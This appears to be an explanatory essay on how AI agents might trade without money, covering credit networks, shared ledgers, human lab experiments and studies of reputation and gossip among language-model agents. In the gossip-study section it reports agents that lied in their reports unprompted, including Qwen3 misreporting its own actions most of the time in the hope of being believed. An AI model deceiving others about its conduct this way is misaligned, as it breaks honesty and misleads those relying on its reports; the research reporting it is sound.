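In a credit network, each agent holds only the IOUs of partners it has chosen, but a transferable IOU can reach agents that have no account with the issuer. For example, the publisher's agent might hold an IOU from the software firm's agent for one code check and give it to a third agent as payment. If the third agent has no code to check and accepts the IOU only because it expects to pass it on, as Menger's traders did with corn, the IOU has begun to work as money.

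Credit and money differ in degree, according to how many parties will hold the issuer's debt. Fleischman and Buchman list four ways to settle a debt: handing over an asset, offsetting a debt in the opposite direction, taking over a debt that the creditor owes to someone else, and issuing a new debt. Most issuers can use the last method only with the few parties willing to hold their debts. Buchman and colleagues describe a source of money as an issuer whose debt nearly everyone is willing to hold. Dandekar and colleagues model a central currency the same way, as a star-shaped network in which everyone gives the bank at the centre unlimited credit.

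An IOU for code checks is a poor candidate for money because few agents need one, nobody can split it, and it may be worthless once the issuer's principal replaces the agent. An IOU for computing time from a large provider would have a better chance, because many agents could use it and anyone could divide it into small amounts. Each agent would still have to believe that others will accept it, and in one experiment with AI agents, their IOUs did not become money.

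If an IOU does become money, the network again has the weakness of a hub. Holders stop checking whether the issuer can deliver, so it can issue more promises than it can keep. If they begin to doubt the issuer, they will all want to redeem at once. The limit on losses still applies, but every agent has extended credit to the same debtor.

### Designs for AI agents

Nobody has yet reported a working network in which AI agents use their own debts to pay one another through intermediaries, but several people have built or designed parts of one.

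*Decentralized Multilateral Netting Engine for High Frequency Autonomous-Agent Transactions* (Tripathi and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system for cancelling debts between AI agents. Agents submit signed IOUs. The system checks the signatures, maps who owes whom, looks for loops of debt and works out each agent's net position. It then instructs an outside payment service to pay the differences, so the agents still need money at the end. The developer yashksaini-coder built AgentPay, an open-source prototype that routes agents' payments through intermediaries, and describes it in *deep dive how autonomous agents pay each other* (2026). AgentPay also relies on an outside system for final settlement, in its case public blockchains.

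*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes the closest system to a credit network. It aims to stop AI agents from paying fraudulent sellers. Agents are linked by limits on how much each trusts another, and a payment goes ahead only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The money moves at once, in a single asset such as a stablecoin, and nobody lends anything. The system sets aside the trust along the route until the buyer rates the work. A good rating releases that trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller equal to the payment. A bad rating destroys it, so a seller that cheats gradually loses the links it needs to be paid.

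The rule that protects lenders in a credit network also protects buyers here. Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, and the amount at risk stayed within the trust that honest agents had given the attackers. They tested the system on a local copy of a blockchain with six months of Ethereum data and artificial payments, not with AI agents making their own choices.

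A cheat could still raise the limit, though it would have to do honest work first. If a seller does ten jobs at 10 cents each for the same buyer, their direct link grows to a dollar, and the seller could then take a dollar for work it never does. Newcomers must also pay a fee to get their first link from one of a set of trusted agents, so an agent without funds can't get one.

Price is also an obstacle, because approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents and most x402 payments are for less than 10 cents. A credit network could avoid most of this cost by using a blockchain only for disputes. Each pair of agents would keep a balance between them, and each agent would sign and store its own entries. Agents could then settle their debts with work, but each would need enough partners willing to give it credit.

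## When a shared record can replace money

In a credit network, an agent can't buy anything on credit until somebody agrees to lend to it. Strangers might still help it if they could see how much it had done for others. They would need a shared record, open to everyone, of who gave what to whom. Economists call such a record memory, and one of them proved in 1998 that, under certain assumptions, it can support any exchange that money can.

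### Kocherlakota's argument

Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, imagines that John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants the apples but has no bananas, so he pays John in money, which John then spends on George's bananas. The money is useless in itself. Its only function is to show George that John gave his apples to somebody. If George already knew this, he could give John the bananas without taking money.

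The general argument has four steps:

1. Take an economy in which people trade for money, and remove the money.
2. Publish every past transaction, so that everyone knows who gave what to whom.
3. Keep an imaginary balance for each agent, which rises when the agent gives and falls when it receives.
4. Have each agent give to others whenever it would have sold to them for money, which means whenever their balance is high enough.

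Suppose the software firm's agent had 10 cents and the publisher's agent had nothing when a shared record replaced their money, so their balances start at 10 and 0. The publisher's agent translates a document for the software firm's agent, and the balances become 0 and 10. The publisher's agent can now get 10 cents' worth of legal work from the law firm's agent, which has never dealt with the publisher's agent but can see its balance in the record. The software firm's agent gets no more help until it raises its balance by checking somebody's code.

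An agent that would work for money will also work for a higher balance in a shared record, because the work takes the same effort and leads to the same help later. Kocherlakota showed this in three standard models of money and concluded that money's only technological role is to keep a record of what people have done.

He proved that this arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to depart from it. It is also an equilibrium for all agents to refuse to help, and the proof does not show which of the two a group will settle on.

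Kocherlakota assumed that no outside authority can force anyone to give. If one could, it could order agents to help each other, and nobody would need money or a record. He also assumed that everyone knows the full history. Even an agent that can't recall its own past trades could look them up in a record of that history.

A full history can also do harm, as Kocherlakota acknowledges in a note. Suppose someone with an inherited tendency to heart disease wants health insurance. An insurer who can see all of that person's medical purchases may work out the risk and refuse cover, which an insurer who sees only how much money the person has could not do. Before people know who has the condition, they would all benefit from insurance that covers it, but the full record makes that insurance impossible.

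AI agents could have the same problem. If a public ledger showed that an agent ran out of computing quota every few weeks, other agents might refuse to join it in the kind of mutual insurance that Maasai herders practise.

### Labels in place of coins

Dentler's lecture notes, *Money Is Memory* (2026), work through the proof with labels instead of balances. Agents meet at random. Half start with one unit of money, and no agent can hold more than one. Dentler replaces having money with the label "good" and having none with the label "bad". When a bad agent meets a good agent that wants something the bad agent can make, the bad agent makes it and the two swap labels. No agent has any reason to help a bad one, because two bad agents that swap labels both stay bad.

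In this model, a full record can do better than money. A sale for money needs a buyer who has some and a seller who has none. That is true in only a quarter of the meetings in which one agent wants what the other can make. With a full record, agents can follow the simpler rule of helping whenever they can and stopping all help if anyone refuses. If helping lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2 and being helped raises it by 1, this rule works when the continuation factor is at least 0.43, while money works only when it is at least 0.6. At 0.7, where both work, agents do four times as well on average with the record as with money.

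Much of this advantage comes from the limit of one unit of money per agent, which Dentler calls a simplification of the model. The threat to stop all help would also be dangerous for software, since one outage could look like a refusal and end all trade.

Dentler points out that the proof doesn't extend to bonds, because a bond is worth something only if the issuer keeps a promise. The same is true of IOUs. Agents can use a shared record to see that an issuer has defaulted, but they can't use it to make the issuer pay.

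### Late and incomplete records

A real ledger may be out of date. *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* (Kocherlakota and Wallace, 1996) models a public record that is updated with past actions only in some rounds. If the chance of an update is p per round, the average wait is 1/p rounds. In this model, when agents are patient enough and the record never updates, the best arrangement uses money alone. When the record updates every round, or nearly every round, money has no role. When updates are rare but do happen, the best arrangement combines money with some help that nobody pays for at the time.

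The helping game gives an idea of how much delay agents could tolerate. Suppose agents take turns to need help, and a cheat accepts help but never gives any. Others help the cheat until the next update and never again after it. When the cheat's turn to help comes, cheating is worth

δ(1 − p)b / [1 − δ²(1 − p)²]

and honest behaviour is worth (δb − c) / (1 − δ²), as before. Take a translation that costs 2 cents and is worth 10, with a continuation factor δ of 0.9. Honesty pays better as long as the average wait for an update is less than about 34 rounds. If the translation costs 8 cents, the wait must be less than two rounds. Agents that exchange cheap favours could therefore manage with a slow ledger, but those that exchange expensive ones would need a fast one.

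Agents may also need to see only a small part of the record. *Money versus Memory II* (Araujo and Camargo, 2009) proved that what their current partner did in the previous round can be enough. Agents always help a partner that refused no one in that round. If the partner did refuse someone, they refuse it just often enough to cancel what it gained. In the helping game with alternating roles, this refusal rate is c/(δb), or 22 per cent for the 2-cent translation.

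This rule needs very little information but is fragile, because an agent is no better off helping than refusing and so has no positive reason to follow it.

Araujo and Camargo also found a case where money works better than a record. If the record lists only what agents gave, no one can tell an agent that refused a request from one that had no chance to help, so any penalty for giving nothing falls on both.

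Money can solve this problem in their example, where each person lives for two periods and the young make goods for the old. Sometimes a young person can't make what an old person wants. The old person has no further use for the money and hands it over anyway, so the young person can still buy something later. AI agents could solve the problem more directly if their ledger recorded requests and refusals as well as deliveries.

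### An experiment with tokens and balances

Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Money is more than memory*, tested whether people would use a record in the way that is possible in theory. In their experiment, 456 students played a helping game in anonymous groups of eight. Each round, a computer paired the players at random, and one player in each pair could help the other. Players switched roles every round.

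A player who refused to help kept 6 points, and the other player got 4. A player who helped got 0 and the other got 20, so helping raised the pair's total from 10 points to 20. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds, and from then on there was a 75 per cent chance of another round. After every round, the players also learned whether all four pairs in their group had the same outcome.

Selfish players could have cooperated fully without tokens or records. Helping costs 6 points now, and being helped in the next round is worth 20 − 4 = 16 points more than being refused. If one refusal ends all help, the threshold is again the cost divided by the benefit, so helping is worthwhile when the continuation factor is above 6/16, or 0.375. The experiment used 0.75, so a player who helps can expect to end up about 13.7 points ahead. The incentive is even stronger during the first 20 rounds, when players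 know that the game will continue.

Bigoni and colleagues ran the game in five versions, or treatments. In Baseline, players had only the rules above. In Money, the four players who were first to need help each started with a token. Tokens were worth no points, but players could trade them for help.

In Memory, each player had a public balance instead. It started at 1 for those who needed help first and at 0 for the others. It rose by 1 when the player gave help and fell by 1 when the player received it, and it could fall below zero without limit. Other players could see only whether a balance was above zero, just as players in Money could see only whether someone had a token.

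Money+Memory had both tokens and balances. In Money Unconstrained, a player who had run out of tokens could create one whenever needed.

Players went through five games, each with a new group. The table shows how often they helped in the fifth game. The experienced players had taken part in an earlier session of the same treatment.

| Treatment | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 47% | 29% |
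| **Memory** | 60% | 55% |
| **Money** | 72% | 95% |
| **Money+Memory** | 62% | 86% |
| **Money Unconstrained** | Lower than Memory | Not run |

Both balances and tokens helped, but tokens helped more, and the gap was much wider among experienced players. The figures for experienced players come from a single session of 24 people per treatment, so they are less certain than those for new players.

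Familiarity with money probably doesn't explain the result. The instructions called the tokens "tickets" and never mentioned buying or selling. In the first game, players with tokens cooperated about 15 percentage points less than players without them, after adjusting for differences between players. The players with tokens seem to have learned during the session to trade them for help.

When players had both tokens and balances, they used the tokens and ignored the balances. New players with both cooperated less than new players with only tokens. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that having two systems made it harder for players to settle on one. Among experienced players, the difference in cooperation between Money and Money+Memory was small enough to be due to chance.

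### Why tokens did better

A player who refused to help in Money got no token, and so usually had nothing to offer when they needed help in the next round. Players refused someone without a token 72 per cent of the time. They had good reason to, because a player who helped someone without a token, such as a free rider who takes help without giving any, got no token either.

In Memory, helping raised a player's balance even if the person helped was already deep in debt, so free riders kept receiving help and ran up large deficits. In Dentler's version of the proof, by contrast, an agent gains nothing by helping another agent with a bad label.

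If everyone had traded help for balances as the theory suggests, half the balances would have been 0 and half 1. In Money, 56 per cent of players had no tokens and 38 per cent had one, which is fairly close. In Memory, only 16 per cent had a balance of 0 and 23 per cent a balance of 1.

Earnings followed the same pattern. The players who helped least earned the most in Baseline and Memory but the least in Money. They made up 28 per cent of players in Baseline and only 8 per cent in Money.

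The Money Unconstrained treatment is the best evidence that scarcity was the reason. Its players still handed over tokens in 59 per cent of meetings, but anyone could create tokens, so free riders never ran out of them. Cooperation was lower than in Memory. However, the treatment had only 48 players.

Bigoni and colleagues also offer a model of the effect. Suppose a share p of players go on helping free riders. A player who refuses to help then loses only the help of the others, so the continuation factor has to be at least

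0.375 / (1 − p)

From the players' choices, they estimated p at 22 per cent in Money, 33 per cent in Money Unconstrained and 45 per cent in Memory. These shares raise the threshold to 0.48, 0.56 and 0.68. All three are still below 0.75, so the model predicts that honest trading should have paid in every treatment. The model explains why players had less reason to be honest in Memory, but not why free riders there earned the most.

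Kocherlakota's theorem concerns what is possible with a full history, so the experiment doesn't refute it. Players in the Memory treatment saw only whether a balance was above zero, because more detail might have let them recognise one another. They also couldn't see why someone had refused to help. Earlier experiments suggest that records work best when they distinguish a selfish refusal from one meant to punish a free rider.

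In an earlier experiment, Camera and Casari (2011, *The coordination value of monetary exchange*) put people in groups of four and gave them more information, but charged them for it. In one treatment, players could pay a point to report whether the other player had helped them. In another, they could pay a point to see what the other player had done over the last six rounds. They filed reports in only 24.5 per cent of cases and looked at records in only 12.1 per cent. Players helped 37.5 per cent of the time when they could file reports and about 49 per cent when they could look at records, compared with 48.2 per cent when there was no record.

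Tokens didn't raise overall cooperation in that experiment either. Players with tokens helped 46.8 per cent of the time. Roles were random, so some players needed help several times in a row and ran out of tokens, while others already held the maximum of two. In about a third of meetings no token could change hands, and players helped in only 12.5 per cent of those meetings, compared with 61.4 per cent of the rest. Scarce tokens discourage free riders, but they also block useful trades when people's needs are uneven.

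### Larger groups

Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, had 448 students play a helping game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32, with the same payoffs and the same information about other players at every size. The chance of meeting the same partner again in the next round fell from 100 per cent in a group of 2 to 3.2 per cent in a group of 32. Cooperation fell as groups grew when players had no tokens, but according to Malory (2013), in *Economists find in large groups, money facilitates cooperation*, it stayed about the same when they had them.

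Camera and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. In a large group, people can rarely return a favour to the person who did it. Large groups are also more likely to include people who follow different rules, and so are less likely to settle on a common one.

Tokens also made players less likely to help for free. Without tokens, players helped for nothing 45.6 per cent of the time. In groups with tokens, they helped someone who couldn't pay only 13.9 per cent of the time. If AI agents reacted the same way, introducing a currency would make it harder for an agent with an empty wallet, such as the code checker, to get help, because agents that might once have helped it as a favour would now expect payment.

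In *Partners or Strangers?*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2019) let 384 students vote on whether to play in fixed pairs or in groups of 12 or 24. Full cooperation created 50 per cent more value per person in the large groups than in pairs. Without tokens, players were reluctant to choose large groups, and cooperation collapsed when they did. Large groups did well only when players had learned to use tokens as money. Bigoni, Camera and Casari describe the earlier evidence that money is especially useful in large groups as inconclusive, and note that other researchers had failed to replicate a related study.

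### Debt limits on a shared ledger

These experiments suggest that a shared ledger probably won't replace money among AI agents unless it limits how much each agent can owe. This is an inference from human subjects, most of them students playing for small sums. It also goes beyond what Bigoni and colleagues tested, because they removed the limit from tokens but never added one to balances.

The students had to discover a rule by trial and error, while a developer could instruct an AI agent to refuse anyone with an empty balance. Reading a ledger would also take an agent very little effort. But agents that work for different principals may have different instructions, and an agent that helps whoever asks would let free riders keep getting help, as some of the students did.

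Building the limit into the ledger would be more reliable, so that agents earn no credit for working for someone who has reached it. With a limit of zero, balances would work just like the tokens in Money. Agents with uneven needs would probably do better with some room for debt. The Sardinian network Sardex already works this way.

Agents using such a ledger would only need to know whether a customer could still pay, which is about as much as the players in Money could see. Publishing only this, instead of full histories, would reveal much less about a principal's business and would avoid most of the problem in Kocherlakota's insurance example. Without such a ledger, agents might have to rely on gossip.

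Debt limits would also contain a kind of fraud that was impossible in the laboratory, where the computer always recorded who had helped whom. A ledger for AI agents would probably have to accept any entry that both agents sign, so two dishonest agents could record work that neither had done. One would spend the resulting credit on real services, and the other would disappear without repaying its debt. With no limit, they could take as much as others were willing to supply, but a limit of 40 cents would hold them to 40 cents' worth of services for each identity they put into debt.

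## Reputation and gossip among AI agents

Agents that have no ledger with debt limits can still ask others about a stranger before helping it. People have long practiced this kind of indirect reciprocity, helping those with a good reputation and avoiding those with a bad one. It requires believable reports of past conduct and a rule for turning that conduct into a reputation.

### How a reputation rule works

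The simplest rule is image scoring, from a 1998 model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. A player's score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, and others help it only if its score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) state in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that this rule can resist cheats only if the chance of knowing a partner's score exceeds c/b, the threshold from the helping game.

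Image scoring has a flaw, though, because it penalizes agents for refusing to help cheats. Suppose everyone starts at zero and agents help anyone with a score of zero or more. A cheat refuses somebody and drops to −1. It then asks the publisher's agent for a translation that would cost 2 cents to make. The rule requires a refusal, but refusing would lower the publisher's agent to −1 as well. It could then lose help worth 10 cents, so it does better to help the cheat.

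Vallinder and Hughes describe a second weakness. When no agents cheat, those that help everyone earn as much as those that check scores, so indiscriminate helpers can become common, and cheats can then exploit them.

Better rules also ask whom an agent refused. If every reputation is either good or bad, theorists have found eight rules that can keep cooperation stable. All eight agree on these points:

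- An agent that helps someone with a good reputation gets a good reputation.
- An agent that refuses someone with a good reputation gets a bad one.
- An agent with a good reputation keeps it when it refuses someone with a bad one.

The eight rules differ on how to judge a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps a bad one, and a bad agent that refuses a bad one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Under any of them, the publisher's agent can turn the cheat away and keep its good reputation.

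These rules need more information than image scoring, because observers can't judge a refusal unless they know the reputation of the agent that was refused. Observers also need to agree on reputations. Suppose the law firm's agent knows about the cheat and refuses it, but the publisher's agent still thinks well of the cheat. The publisher's agent will then mark down the law firm's agent for following the rule, and may refuse it in turn. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis in which the eight rules could lose their stability once agents held different information. Gossip that reaches everyone reduces this problem, because they all at least start from the same reports.

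### Punishing with words

Polly Wiessner, who studied hxaro gifts, also looked at how the Ju/'hoansi deal with people who break the rules. Her 2005 study drew on 308 conversations. People punished rule-breakers mainly with words, ranging from jokes and mockery through complaints to harsh criticism.

Talking about an offense harms the speaker much less than a fight or a broken partnership, though it can still start a quarrel with someone whose help the speaker may need later. It gives the offender a chance to make amends, and others who hear it learn what the group expects.

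Criticism can also shame the person who hears it. Nobody has shown that it shames AI agents, so among them it would have to work by leading others to withhold future help from the offender.

### An early test on 2024 models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop a reputation rule on their own. In their experiment, 12 agents played a helping game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. The giver chose how much to hand over, and the receiver got double that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving for 12 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. They never met the same partner twice, so they couldn't use direct reciprocity.

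Before giving, an agent saw what share of its resources the receiver had given away when it was last the giver. The agent also saw what the receiver's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This was just enough information for the agent to tell whether a receiver had refused to give out of selfishness or to punish a cheat.

Vallinder and Hughes ran a game among AI agents for ten generations, five times each with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every agent in a run used the same model. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents in each generation survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the next game.

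The measure of cooperation was the average amount that agents held at the end. If givers always gave everything, then after the first round half the agents would have 0 and half would have 30, for an average of 15. The average would then double in each of the remaining 11 rounds, reaching 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

None of the models came near that. In a shorter version of the study with the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plotted Claude's runs on a scale up to 6,000 units, Gemini's up to 600 and GPT-4o's up to 40. Only Claude became more cooperative over the generations. GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five runs, and several Gemini runs improved and then collapsed.

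The strategies help to explain this. A typical GPT-4o agent started by giving 20 per cent in the first generation and 6 per cent in the tenth. Claude's opening gift was 62 per cent by the tenth generation, and its strategy had become a formula that gave most weight to the receiver's own last gift and less to the gifts of earlier partners.

Claude's success also depended on how a run began. First-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average in the three runs that succeeded, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may need a minimum of early generosity, but five runs are too few to establish this.

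In another version, a giver could spend some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the receiver's. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents punished in fewer than one in a thousand and ended up somewhat richer, perhaps because the mere possibility of punishment deterred free riders.

When agents could see only one step back instead of three, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. This fits the theory that a good rule must take into account whom an agent refused, although an agent also learns more from a longer history about how generous the whole group is.

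The survival rule made cooperation harder than in an ordinary market, because whoever received a gift was also a rival for one of the six places. All three models are now old, so their ranking matters little. The more lasting result is that the same model, with the same instructions, built a cooperative group only some of the time.

### Gossip in place of records

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents accurate records. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents have only each other's word. The system, called ALIGN, works as follows:

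1. Two agents meet, and one decides whether to help the other.
2. Only those two see what happened.
3. The receiver picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message about the giver.
4. Every agent can read all the messages before its own next decision.

The three negative tones resemble the kinds of talk in Wiessner's study, which Zhu and colleagues cite as evidence that graded criticism can enforce norms.

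The main test was a helping game with nine agents, in which the helper lost 1 point and the recipient gained 5. Each of the 36 possible pairs met once, and each agent had four chances to help and four to be helped.

Zhu and colleagues first worked out what purely self-interested agents should do. If everyone knows when the game will end, nobody should help, even if all actions are public, for the same reason that nobody should lend to an agent with a known shutdown date. If the game has no known end but only the two partners see each action, nobody should help either, because future partners won't find out. If the game has no known end and gossip is public, helping can be an equilibrium when the continuation factor is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here.

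The last result assumes that receivers report honestly. In the proof, a receiver's payoff doesn't depend on what it reports, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A real customer could have a reason to lie, for example if it could get a discount by threatening a supplier with a bad report. Everyone refusing and ignoring the gossip is also an equilibrium.

The table shows how often agents helped. Zhu and colleagues divided the models into chat models, which answer directly, and reasoning models, which are meant to work through a problem first. The continuation factor was 0.99.

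| Model | No known end, no gossip | No known end, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
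| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip had a large effect on every model. Without it, six of the eight never helped at all.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while chat models often help when doing so doesn't benefit them. The table supports the claim about reasoning models better than the claim about chat models. GPT-4o Mini accounts for most of the excess help, and LLaMA 4 Maverick for most of the rest. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, which are the same model with reasoning turned on or off, and they behaved almost alike.

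Those two differed more clearly when Zhu and colleagues lowered the continuation factor to 0.1, where helping no longer benefits the helper. DeepSeek never helped when it reasoned first, but helped 27 per cent of the time when it didn't reason first. GPT-4o Mini helped every time. But Kimi-K2, from the reasoning group, still helped about half the time.

Reasoning models and chat models also gossiped differently. Both nearly always praised an agent that had helped. After a refusal, reasoning models criticised the giver about three-quarters of the time, while chat models mostly stayed neutral. Others can still learn what happened from a neutral report, but they can't tell from it that the group disapproves.

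Zhu and colleagues also built a small market closer to real trade. Six sellers chose whether to supply high or low quality, and six buyers could leave public reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, sellers chose high quality 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with them. With o4-mini, reviews made almost no difference because sellers already chose high quality 82 per cent of the time without them.

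### Free riders and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never helped or gossiped. Others helped it less after 30 encounters than after eight, as bad reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, two agents refused everyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

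Some agents also lied without being told to. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a partner for cooperating when the partner had just refused to help. Another, running on Qwen3, condemned a partner that had helped it. Cooperation continued despite a few such false reports.

Cooperation was less secure when givers could also report on themselves. DeepSeek's reasoning model still always helped and told the truth, and o4-mini came close to doing both. Qwen3 went from helping 69 per cent of the time to never helping, and it reported its own actions truthfully only 36 per cent of the time. Its reasoning in one case was that a false claim might be believed in the first round, when nobody had a track record. Helping fell to 22 per cent for Kimi-K2 and 15 per cent for LLaMA 4 Maverick. Allowing self-reports therefore ended most cooperation in three of the eight models, although Zhu and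 colleagues call the system robust.

In the test most useful to a designer, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the digits had no agreed meaning, o4-mini helped only 20 per cent of the time. One of its agents reasoned that signals nobody can interpret can't bring later rewards. When the researchers told the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini helped 99 per cent of the time, as often as with full gossip. Four of the eight models did at least as well with the agreed digits as with messages, and the other four did worse. Much of the benefit of gossip therefore seems to come from a shared understanding of what a report means, which a fixed form could also provide.

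### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Reputation did much worse in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares four ways to make cooperation pay. Each is a change to a game in which selfish players would otherwise fail to cooperate. There were four such games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2.
- In the Public Goods Game, each of three players can pay 1 point to give all three half a point.
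- In the Trust Game, one player can invest, and the other can share the proceeds or keep them.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price and both receive the lower one, but whoever named it gets a bonus at the other's expense.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

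In the repetition condition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of playing another round together after each round. In the reputation condition, the game continued with the same probability, but players changed partners and saw what their new partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done.

Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect". Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. In both cases, the players proposed the terms and voted on them.

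In the table, 0 is the result when everyone defects, and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The first column of scores is for a population with an equal share of each model. For the second, Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After switching |
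|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players. But repeated play lost almost half its effect when partners changed, even though players could see what their new partners had done. The fuller record did no better than the shorter one, and the apparent drop from 0.32 to 0.23 is within the margin of error.

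Contracts did best, but they rely on a common currency, which the agents considered here lack. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other does. If both agree that a defector pays 2 points to a partner who cooperates, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2 points instead of 0. Two cooperators still get 2 points each and two defectors 1 each, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. This works only because players can transfer points and the points are worth the same to both, which makes them much like money. Enforcement of the contract is also automatic.

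Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers are often impossible. If the software firm's agent breaks a contract and has no money, it can settle the penalty only by checking code, and someone must then make it do so. Mediation avoids this problem because it requires no transfer. However, both agents must trust the mediator and let it act for them, which a principal may not allow.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation came last because an agent has to interpret a history, predict what its partner will do, and decide how to respond, whereas with a contract it can see what each action will earn. Tewolde also points out that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging those histories, which fits the result with o4-mini and the undefined digits. Other reputation systems could therefore do better.

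The high scores in Zhu and colleagues' gossip study don't prove that gossip works better than records. Recipients of help gained five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, and future payoffs counted for more. Each group in the gossip study also ran on a single model, while CoopEval mixed six, and copies of one model may cooperate more easily.

### What resembles human behaviour

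AI agents and people both shut out those who have cheated. Under CoopEval's reputation mechanism, agents defected at least 80 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. The agents may be stricter than people, since the students in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment kept helping free riders who were deep in debt.

The agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. People normally trust someone with a record of helping more than they trust a stranger. If agents get more cooperation with no history than with a good record, they have little reason to build a good record.

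Agents also differed from people when they had no information. In Bigoni and colleagues' baseline game, students who could see no one's record still helped 47 per cent of the time. Most models in the gossip study never helped without gossip. Tewolde and colleagues found that AI agents gave more when the return came from the person they had helped than when it came from a third party, and they cite an experiment in which people did the reverse. The comparison is loose, because that experiment tested whether people who receive help pass it on to others.

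Some of these differences probably come from the prompts. Zhu and colleagues told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, while the students got no such instruction. With gossip turned on, the prompt also warned givers that the message about them would be permanent and visible to everyone. It encouraged agents to think about their reputation, though it didn't tell them to cooperate.

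Small changes in the prompt also affected cooperation. The prompt in the main tests included hints on how to find an equilibrium. When Zhu and colleagues removed them, cooperation rose from 60 to 91 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fell from 94 to 58 per cent with LLaMA 4 Maverick. A company that relied on one of these models would have to test its own prompt.

Other patterns may come from the models' training text, which contains a great deal about famous games. The models in CoopEval did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or because it is so common in training text. An agent that has read many accounts of tit-for-tat may recognise the game and play it well, but do worse in an unfamiliar dispute, such as one over a late translation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* makes the related point that the gossip experiments show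 what gossip adds for a model that already knows how people reason about one another.

Researchers can partly control for wording that hints at the expected answer. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) describes asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions labelled X and Y, because the words "cooperate" and "defect" could give the answer away. *SODE* (2026) separates two motives that gossip experiments usually mix. In one test, agents see a partner's reputation. In another, they are told that their own choice will be either publicly recorded or anonymous. An agent that passes only the first test would avoid partners known to cheat, but might itself cheat when its choices were anonymous.

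### Reciprocity on an open platform

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gives some idea of what agents do outside experiments. People set up the agents, which then post and comment on their own.

Researchers have measured reciprocity on Moltbook as the share of links between agents that run both ways, meaning that each agent has commented on the other's posts. Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that 19.7 per cent of links were mutual in the first three and a half days, compared with 30 to 70 per cent on some human networks. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reported 3.3 per cent over the first 40 days in *Form Without Function*. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports 2.7 per cent for a larger network of 1.19 million links.

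The pattern persisted into summer. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook up to the end of July with Reddit over a similar period in 2008. Exchanges on Moltbook mostly ran one way, while early Reddit had more replies in both directions. By their counts, only a quarter of active Moltbook accounts ever commented, compared with 41 per cent on Reddit.

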